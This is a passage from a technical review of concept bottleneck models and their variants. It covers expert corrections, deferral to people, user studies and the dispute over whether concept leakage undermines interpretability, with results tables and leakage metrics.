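The main experiments use γ = 1.1, so an error that remains after six answers counts 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.8 times as much as an error at the start. Training therefore puts the most weight on errors that remain after the model has received help. The first part, *L*_roll, trains the policy to make the same choices as Skyline, which is possible because the correct label is known during training.

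The table shows task accuracy in per cent when the researchers corrected groups of concepts in random order. The CBM is jointly trained.

| Task | Model | No corrections | Half corrected | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | CBM | 75.0 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| | CEM | 79.0 | 89.7 | 96.8 |
| | IntCEM | 78.0 | 96.1 | 99.9 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | CBM | 59.7 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| | CEM | 75.5 | 82.3 | 91.5 |
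| | IntCEM | 74.7 | 85.9 | 96.5 |
| CelebA, 6 concepts | CBM | 24.2 | 27.2 | 29.4 |
| | CEM | 31.0 | 38.8 | 48.1 |
| | IntCEM | 38.1 | 52.0 | 70.0 |

The IntCEM loses about one point on CUB when nobody corrects it but gains much more when somebody does. It also beats the ordinary CBM on the full set of CUB concepts, where the CEM had tended to gain less from corrections. When its own policy chose which concepts to ask about, it scored 99.2%, 90.7% and 62.0% on the three tasks after half the concepts were corrected.

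The learned policy is less impressive than the training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues described its choices as equal to or better than those of CooP, an earlier rule that favours concepts that the model is unsure of and that could change the predicted label. This holds on their handwritten digit tasks, but CooP was slightly ahead on all three photograph tasks with the same IntCEM, for instance by 65.5% to 62.0% on CelebA with half the concepts corrected. The learned policy is faster on the photograph tasks, taking about 40% less time to choose a concept on CUB.

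All these figures assume an oracle that always gives correct concept values. When the researchers deliberately entered wrong values, the IntCEM's accuracy fell drastically after only a few, while the CEM's fell less. The drop was steeper when the IntCEM's own policy chose the concepts, presumably because it picks those with the most influence on the label. The researchers had expected this, because training rewards the model for relying on whatever values it receives. The IntCEM therefore depends more than the CEM on the oracle assumption that Collins and colleagues had criticised, and the IntCEM paper leaves human uncertainty to future work.

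### Deciding when to ask at all

One response is to let the model learn when a person is likely to outperform it. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Espinosa Zarlenga was a co-author, but Weller and Jamnik were not.

In their model, each concept predictor and the label predictor have an extra possible output, "defer", which passes the question to a person. For each concept, a wrong answer from the model carries a penalty of 1. Deferring carries a penalty of λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. If the model would be wrong 30% of the time on some concept and the person 20% of the time, the expected penalty is λ + 0.2 for deferring and 0.3 for not deferring, so deferring is better only when λ is below 0.1. The model has to learn these error rates from examples that include the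 person's own answers, including the wrong ones.

Deferring was most useful when the concepts were incomplete. On a set of photographs where the concepts can't separate deer from cats, the model reached 98.4% accuracy when there was no penalty for deferring, and it still predicted 82% of the labels itself. As the penalty increased, accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the level of an ordinary CBM.

On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated a fallible person by drawing concept answers from the annotators' recorded uncertainty, as the 2023 study had done. A model that could defer concepts to this person did no better than one that could defer only the final label. In one example, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts for a sparrow partly hidden by grass, and some of the person's answers were wrong. Concepts that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, because the feature isn't clearly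 visible in the image.

Deferral therefore limits the damage from unreliable people but can't supply knowledge that nobody has. The people in these experiments were simulated or had labelled the images beforehand, so the experiments didn't show how well deferral works in live use.

### People working with a model

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested CBMs with people who could correct them during the task. Twelve participants with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 other people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model suggesting moves. Concept explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and the trust people gained from making corrections was sometimes misplaced.

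Participants used sliders, so they could enter intermediate values such as 0.7. In the skin study, 45 of the 93 corrections were either intermediate values or repeated changes to the same concept, as were 160 of the 243 in the blackjack study. Some of these may express doubt, but people also moved the sliders to see what the model would do, and a model can't distinguish between the two.

The study was small, with about 13 people in each blackjack group, and it had no group working without a model. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test at the University of Trento, with 705 participants after exclusions. Pugnana is a co-author, but nobody on the paper is from Cambridge.

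In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight, so someone who always followed it would score 80%. They assigned participants to four levels of support. The table gives participants' accuracy in per cent.

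| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts the user can change | 83 | 83 |

Both kinds of concept support beat no support in both studies, but neither was significantly better than showing the label alone. In the sparrow study, the label alone did not significantly beat no support. This does not show that concepts helped more than the label, because the direct comparison, between 79% and 83%, was not significant.

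People used the controls sensibly. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. For emails, where whether a message has an "operational tone" is more a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%.

About a third of the people who had the controls never used them (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, accuracy in the sparrow study rose to 86%, against 79% with the label only. This difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.049), and it is the main evidence for their claim that CBMs can outperform support from an uninterpretable model.

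Self-selection is an obvious concern. People who click on concepts may be more careful, while the label-only group still includes its careless members because they had no concepts to ignore. The researchers acknowledged this but thought it unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement for emails. That reply is only partly convincing. In the detailed email results, the exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer with adjustable concepts, relative to the label alone, from about 1.15 to about 1.4. This was not significant, but the shift was in the same direction.

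The comparison between items provides somewhat better evidence. In the sparrow study, people were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79% of those where they didn't, in an analysis that allows for differences between participants and between photographs. There was no such gap for emails. This fits the researchers' view that corrections help when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see, although people may also have intervened on the photographs where the answer was clearest to them.

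Exclusions in the sparrow study were also uneven. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group without support and 9 were in the group with adjustable concepts. To even out the group sizes, the researchers had to choose the groups for the last 151 recruits. The results were the same for the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned at random. If the checks removed careless people, they should have raised accuracy most in the group without support, so the uneven exclusions probably didn't create the concepts' advantage.

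Both studies used an independently trained CBM with six concepts and a linear label predictor, rather than a CEM or an IntCEM. Users could only switch a concept on or off, not enter a probability such as 70%. The researchers chose sparrow photographs in which all six features were clearly visible and checked the annotations by hand. This was sensible for a first test, but it excluded the hidden tails and doubtful colours that had caused problems in CUB-S.

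## The dispute over whether leakage makes these models unreliable

People who disagree about leakage are often addressing different questions. Leaked information can change a model's accuracy, how it responds to corrections, and whether the concepts it displays account for its answer. Evidence on one of these doesn't settle the others. For example, a model can be accurate and respond well to corrections even if the concepts it displays account poorly for its answer.

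### The case against leakage

Parisini and colleagues call a concept-based model interpretable if a person can trace its output uniquely to the values of meaningful concepts. Their example of a failure is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the number for tumour grade because doing so reduces its training error. A clinician who reads that number doesn't know that it also reflects spread. Correcting the grade may then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

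Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each concept's representation for predicting that concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a representation could contain the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

To measure the extra information, they left some facts about each image off the concept list. They then estimated how much a model's representations reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what could be learned from the true concepts. MPI3D is a set of pictures of a robot arm holding objects. The task is to name the object's shape, and one withheld fact is its horizontal position. In CUB, they withheld 15 groups of attributes. The table includes their own proposal, the minimal CBM, which adds a penalty for anything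 in a representation that its concept can't predict. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MPI3D: uncertainty removed | MPI3D: task accuracy | CUB: uncertainty removed | CUB: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 35.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
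| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the CEM's vectors contained more of the withheld information than the network without concepts did. They also contained information about the object's vertical position, which is irrelevant to the task. But CEMs weren't always the leakiest models, and on CUB the first three rows were nearly the same.

The strong penalty removed the leakage on MPI3D, but also most of the accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss shouldn't count against the model, because it shows that the predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. Their argument follows from their aim, but the lost accuracy still matters to a user who needs to know what the object is.

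They also found that correcting several concepts sometimes increased an ordinary CBM's error. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On a set of animal photographs where every model leaked little, all the methods responded about equally well.

### Measuring leakage, and finding it in CEMs

Weller, Jamnik, Espinosa Zarlenga and four co-authors had proposed two scores for leakage in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). For the oracle impurity score (OIS), a small network tries to predict the true value of one concept from the model's representation of another. A second network tries to do so from the other concept's true value. If the representation of "black wings" predicts "black tail" better than the true value does, it contains something extra. With *k* concepts, the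 score is

OIS = (2/*k*)·‖π(*ĉ*, *c*) − π(*c*, *c*)‖,

where the first table π records how well each representation predicts each concept, the second does the same for the true values, and the bars measure the overall size of the difference. The niche impurity score (NIS) looks for information spread over several representations. It measures how well a group of them can jointly predict a concept that isn't in the group.

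Parisini and colleagues tested both scores on "hard" CBMs, independently trained models that round each concept to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. They treat these models as free of leakage, but both scores were well above zero. The NIS also tended to be lower, not higher, in models with more leakage. The OIS varied widely when they scored the same model repeatedly, because computing it requires training new networks each time. It also doesn't measure information about the label, which they found to be the main form of leakage.

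Their replacement compares mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For concept *i*, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTL_*i* = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*_*i*; *y*) − *I*(*c*_*i*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *I*(*ĉ*_*i*; *y*) is the information about the label in the model's concept value, *I*(*c*_*i*; *y*) is the information in the true value, and *H*(*y*) is the initial uncertainty about the label. A second score does the same for pairs of concepts. Across eight test settings, CTL had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that CBMs lost to leakage once every concept was correct. For the OIS, the range was −0.06 to 0.82.

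Almudévar and colleagues got results more favourable to the OIS, which had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 with their own leakage measure on five datasets. They compared different kinds of model, whereas Parisini and colleagues compared CBMs that differed mainly in how strongly training penalised concept errors. The OIS may therefore be good enough for comparing designs but too noisy for tuning a single design. Almudévar and colleagues didn't test the NIS, so they leave the objection to it unanswered.

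Parisini and colleagues found that the CEMs with the most label information in their vectors were also the most accurate, while concept accuracy didn't track task accuracy. A heavier penalty on concept errors reduced leakage in the displayed probabilities but increased the information about other concepts in the vectors, so someone who checked only the probabilities would conclude that the model had improved.

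They also identified "alignment leakage", a side effect of RandInt. Because interventions during training always select the correct vector, the model can learn to put better evidence about the label in that vector. When an expert marks a bird's wings as white, the prediction may then improve because the expert has selected the vector with better evidence, not because of anything the model has learned about white wings. They found this on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others. A CEM can therefore respond well to corrections while leaking heavily, so a good response doesn't show that its explanation is complete.

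### Leakage poisoning

Leaked information can also prevent corrections from working when the input is unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) named this problem and proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. Jamnik, but not Weller, was a co-author.

Suppose an X-ray is noisy but a radiologist can still read it. In an ordinary CBM, correcting a concept sets its unit to 0 or 1, so once the radiologist has corrected every concept, nothing from the noisy image reaches the label predictor. In a CEM, the correction selects *c*⁺ or *c*⁻, but the network has computed both from the noisy image. The label predictor may therefore receive vectors unlike those it was trained on, even when every concept is right. In the experiments, CBMs with all concepts corrected were equally accurate on clean and noisy images, while CEMs were much less accurate on the noisy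 ones.

Their remedy, MixCEM, learns a fixed pair of vectors for each concept, which are the same for every image. It adds an image-specific part that shrinks when the model is unsure about the concept:

*c*_*i*⁺ = *c̄*_*i*⁺ + (1 − *H*(*p*_*i*))·*r*_*i*⁺(*x*),

and likewise for *c*_*i*⁻. Here *c̄*_*i*⁺ is the fixed vector, *r*_*i*⁺(*x*) is the image-specific part, and *H*(*p*_*i*) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction, from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when *p*_*i* is 0.5. At *p*_*i* = 0.9, about 53% of the image-specific part remains, and at 0.5 none does. Training also drops the image-specific parts at random and penalises label errors made from the fixed vectors and true concepts alone, so that the model can fall back on them.

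The method depends on the model being less certain about unfamiliar images. The model was less certain about the noisy photographs in their tests, but a model that is confidently wrong would still let the distortion through.

On clean images, MixCEM was at worst about two points less accurate than the best concept-based model. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the CEM's and 41% higher than the IntCEM's. It was still fragile without corrections. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% and the CEM's from 74.4% to 24.1%.

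Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also proposed that, after a correction, a model should at minimum be as accurate as the best possible predictor that knows only the corrected concepts. Among models that leak to make up for missing concepts, only MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, though not on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with automatically generated concepts. But corrections didn't always restore MixCEM's accuracy on clean images, and an expert can't correct a concept that noise has made unreadable.

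### The defence of benign leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Espinosa Zarlenga, by then at Oxford, was the sole author.

The argument is that a practical model has to leak. Most real concept lists are incomplete, so a model confined to the concepts is less accurate, and users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy for a better explanation. The minimal CBM's sharp drop in accuracy on MPI3D supports this.

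Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if each concept's representation splits into a part *C̄*_*i* that a correction changes and a residual part *R*_*i* that holds other information, and if two conditions hold. In the formulas, *I*(*A*; *B* | *C*) is the information that *A* gives about *B* when *C* is already known.

- Sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The residual parts together contain nearly all the information about the label *Y* that is in the input *X* but not in the concepts *C*.
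- Localisation: *I*(*Y*; *C̄*_*i* | *R*_*i*, *Ĉ*_−*i*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*_*i* | *C*_−*i*). The changeable part of concept *i* adds about as much information about the label as the true concept adds to the other concepts. The subscript −*i* means "all except *i*".

Suppose a list of bird concepts includes wing colour but not beak length. Sufficiency requires the residual parts to contain beak length if it helps identify the species. Localisation requires wing colour information to be in the part an expert can change, with no second copy elsewhere that would make the correction ineffective.

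These conditions don't guarantee that corrections work, as Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges. A Hybrid CBM can satisfy both while its label predictor largely ignores the corrected concepts. The proposed remedy is an extra training loss:

*L*_int = average of *L*_label(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*).

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that sufficiency is maximised by minimising the label error that remains after someone has set every concept to its true value. The proof assumes that corrections are already localised and that the label predictor is flexible enough.

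Localisation rests on the hypothesis that if training always supplies a concept's true value in the same place, a neural network will learn to read it there rather than encode it again elsewhere. Reading it there is simpler, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with *L*_int but no penalty for wrong concepts, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values when computing *L*_int. When they were not overwritten, those units predicted their concepts with an average score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

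The main test used a version of CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts. It compared an independently trained CBM, the standard example of a model with little leakage, to a Hybrid CBM that had 500 spare units and was trained with *L*_int.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with *L*_int |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept score (100 is perfect, 50 is chance) | 93.90 | 93.65 |

With *L*_int, corrections also helped the Hybrid CBM, which had barely responded to them before. The same loss made CEMs respond to corrections without RandInt, and results were similar on four other datasets. The one exception was a jointly trained CBM that used only 9 of 85 concepts on animal photographs. Correcting it at first lowered its accuracy, because each correction overwrote the unit that contained the leaked information.

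Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models in the table use concepts. For each species, the models shared on average 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs. Two independent CBMs from different training runs shared 4.45, while a Hybrid CBM trained without *L*_int shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent CBM does.

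The test is strong evidence on accuracy and good evidence on corrections, but the weights are weaker evidence on explanation. The five largest weights don't show the combined effect of 500 spare units. The values of these units have no fixed range, so a unit with a small weight can still have a large effect. The gap in accuracy means the leaky model was right, and the other wrong, on at least a quarter of the test birds. Better concept predictions can't account for this, because the concept scores were nearly equal. For many of those birds, the leaky model's predictions must have depended on information it didn't display.

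Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This confuses explaining why a bird belongs to a species, which an incomplete list can't fully do, with explaining the model's answer. In an independent CBM, the displayed concept values fully determine that answer, right or wrong, because the label predictor receives nothing else.

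The defence also calls most claims that leakage harms interpretability unfalsifiable, because the researchers who make them haven't defined interpretability. That isn't fair to Parisini and colleagues, who gave a definition that the leaky Hybrid CBM doesn't meet. A partial explanation can still be useful, as Espinosa Zarlenga argues, but users need to know that it is partial. The defence also sets aside concerns about misleading correlations in the training data because these affect neural networks in general. Its main tests don't cover the unfamiliar inputs that cause leakage poisoning.

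### Correcting only some of the concepts

*L*_int prepares a model for the case where every concept is correct, but a user with a hundred concepts to check may correct only three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) examines the effect of such partial corrections. Its five authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Parisini's co-author Christopher Banerji, so the reply comes from both sides of the dispute.

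They first prove that a correct intervention can do unlimited harm even when localisation is exact and sufficiency is as close to exact as one likes. Their proof uses one known concept *C* and one missing factor *U*, each 0 or 1. With a multiplier of 10, the label is *Y* = *C* + 10·*U*. The model has a spare unit, which is 1 if the predicted concept differs from *U* and 0 if they match. The label predictor recovers *U* by comparing the spare unit with the predicted concept.

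Suppose *C* and *U* are both 1, so the label is 11, but the model wrongly predicts that the concept is 0. The spare unit is then 1. The label predictor correctly infers that *U* is 1 and outputs 0 + 10 = 10, which is wrong by 1. If a person then corrects the concept to 1, the spare unit stays at 1, so the label predictor infers that *U* is 0 and outputs 1, which is wrong by 10. A larger multiplier makes the harm larger. The shortfall in sufficiency depends only on how often the concept prediction is wrong, and approaches zero as those errors become rare.

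This weakens the claim that the two conditions are a guarantee more than it counts against the training method. The example has only one concept, so correcting that concept is exactly what *L*_int trains the model to handle, and *L*_int would heavily penalise the error.

Verghese and colleagues trained Hybrid CBMs on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In models trained with *L*_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average label loss. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the result was at some point worse than with no corrections. The researchers suggest that partial corrections create combinations of concepts and spare-unit values that the label predictor hasn't learned to handle. Corrections did harm more often when the concept set explained less of the label.

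They therefore added a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

*L*_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_after − ℓ_before),

where ℓ is the label loss before or after correcting one more concept, starting from a random set of concepts already corrected. This reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4%, while task accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The harm was very small on average. A sequence counted as harmful if the average loss over the test photographs rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any intermediate point. With *L*_int alone, the worst intermediate state raised the loss by 0.0054, averaged over the concept sets, which is roughly equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 70% to 69.6%. With the new loss, the increase was 0.0004. The loss may have risen more for individual photographs among the 2,374 tested, which matters because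 a user corrects one photograph at a time.

The benefit of full correction was also small, at 0.0019 with *L*_int alone. One likely reason is that Verghese and colleagues used CUB's noisy labels for individual images. Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier test used the voted labels, where every correction also gives the model a clue to the species. The large gains in that test may therefore overstate what a person could achieve by describing a single photograph.

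All of these experiments used Hybrid CBMs, not CEMs. RandInt trains a CEM on partial corrections, which might protect it, but each correction also brings in a different vector with its own information from the image. This work did not test how often partial corrections harm a CEM.
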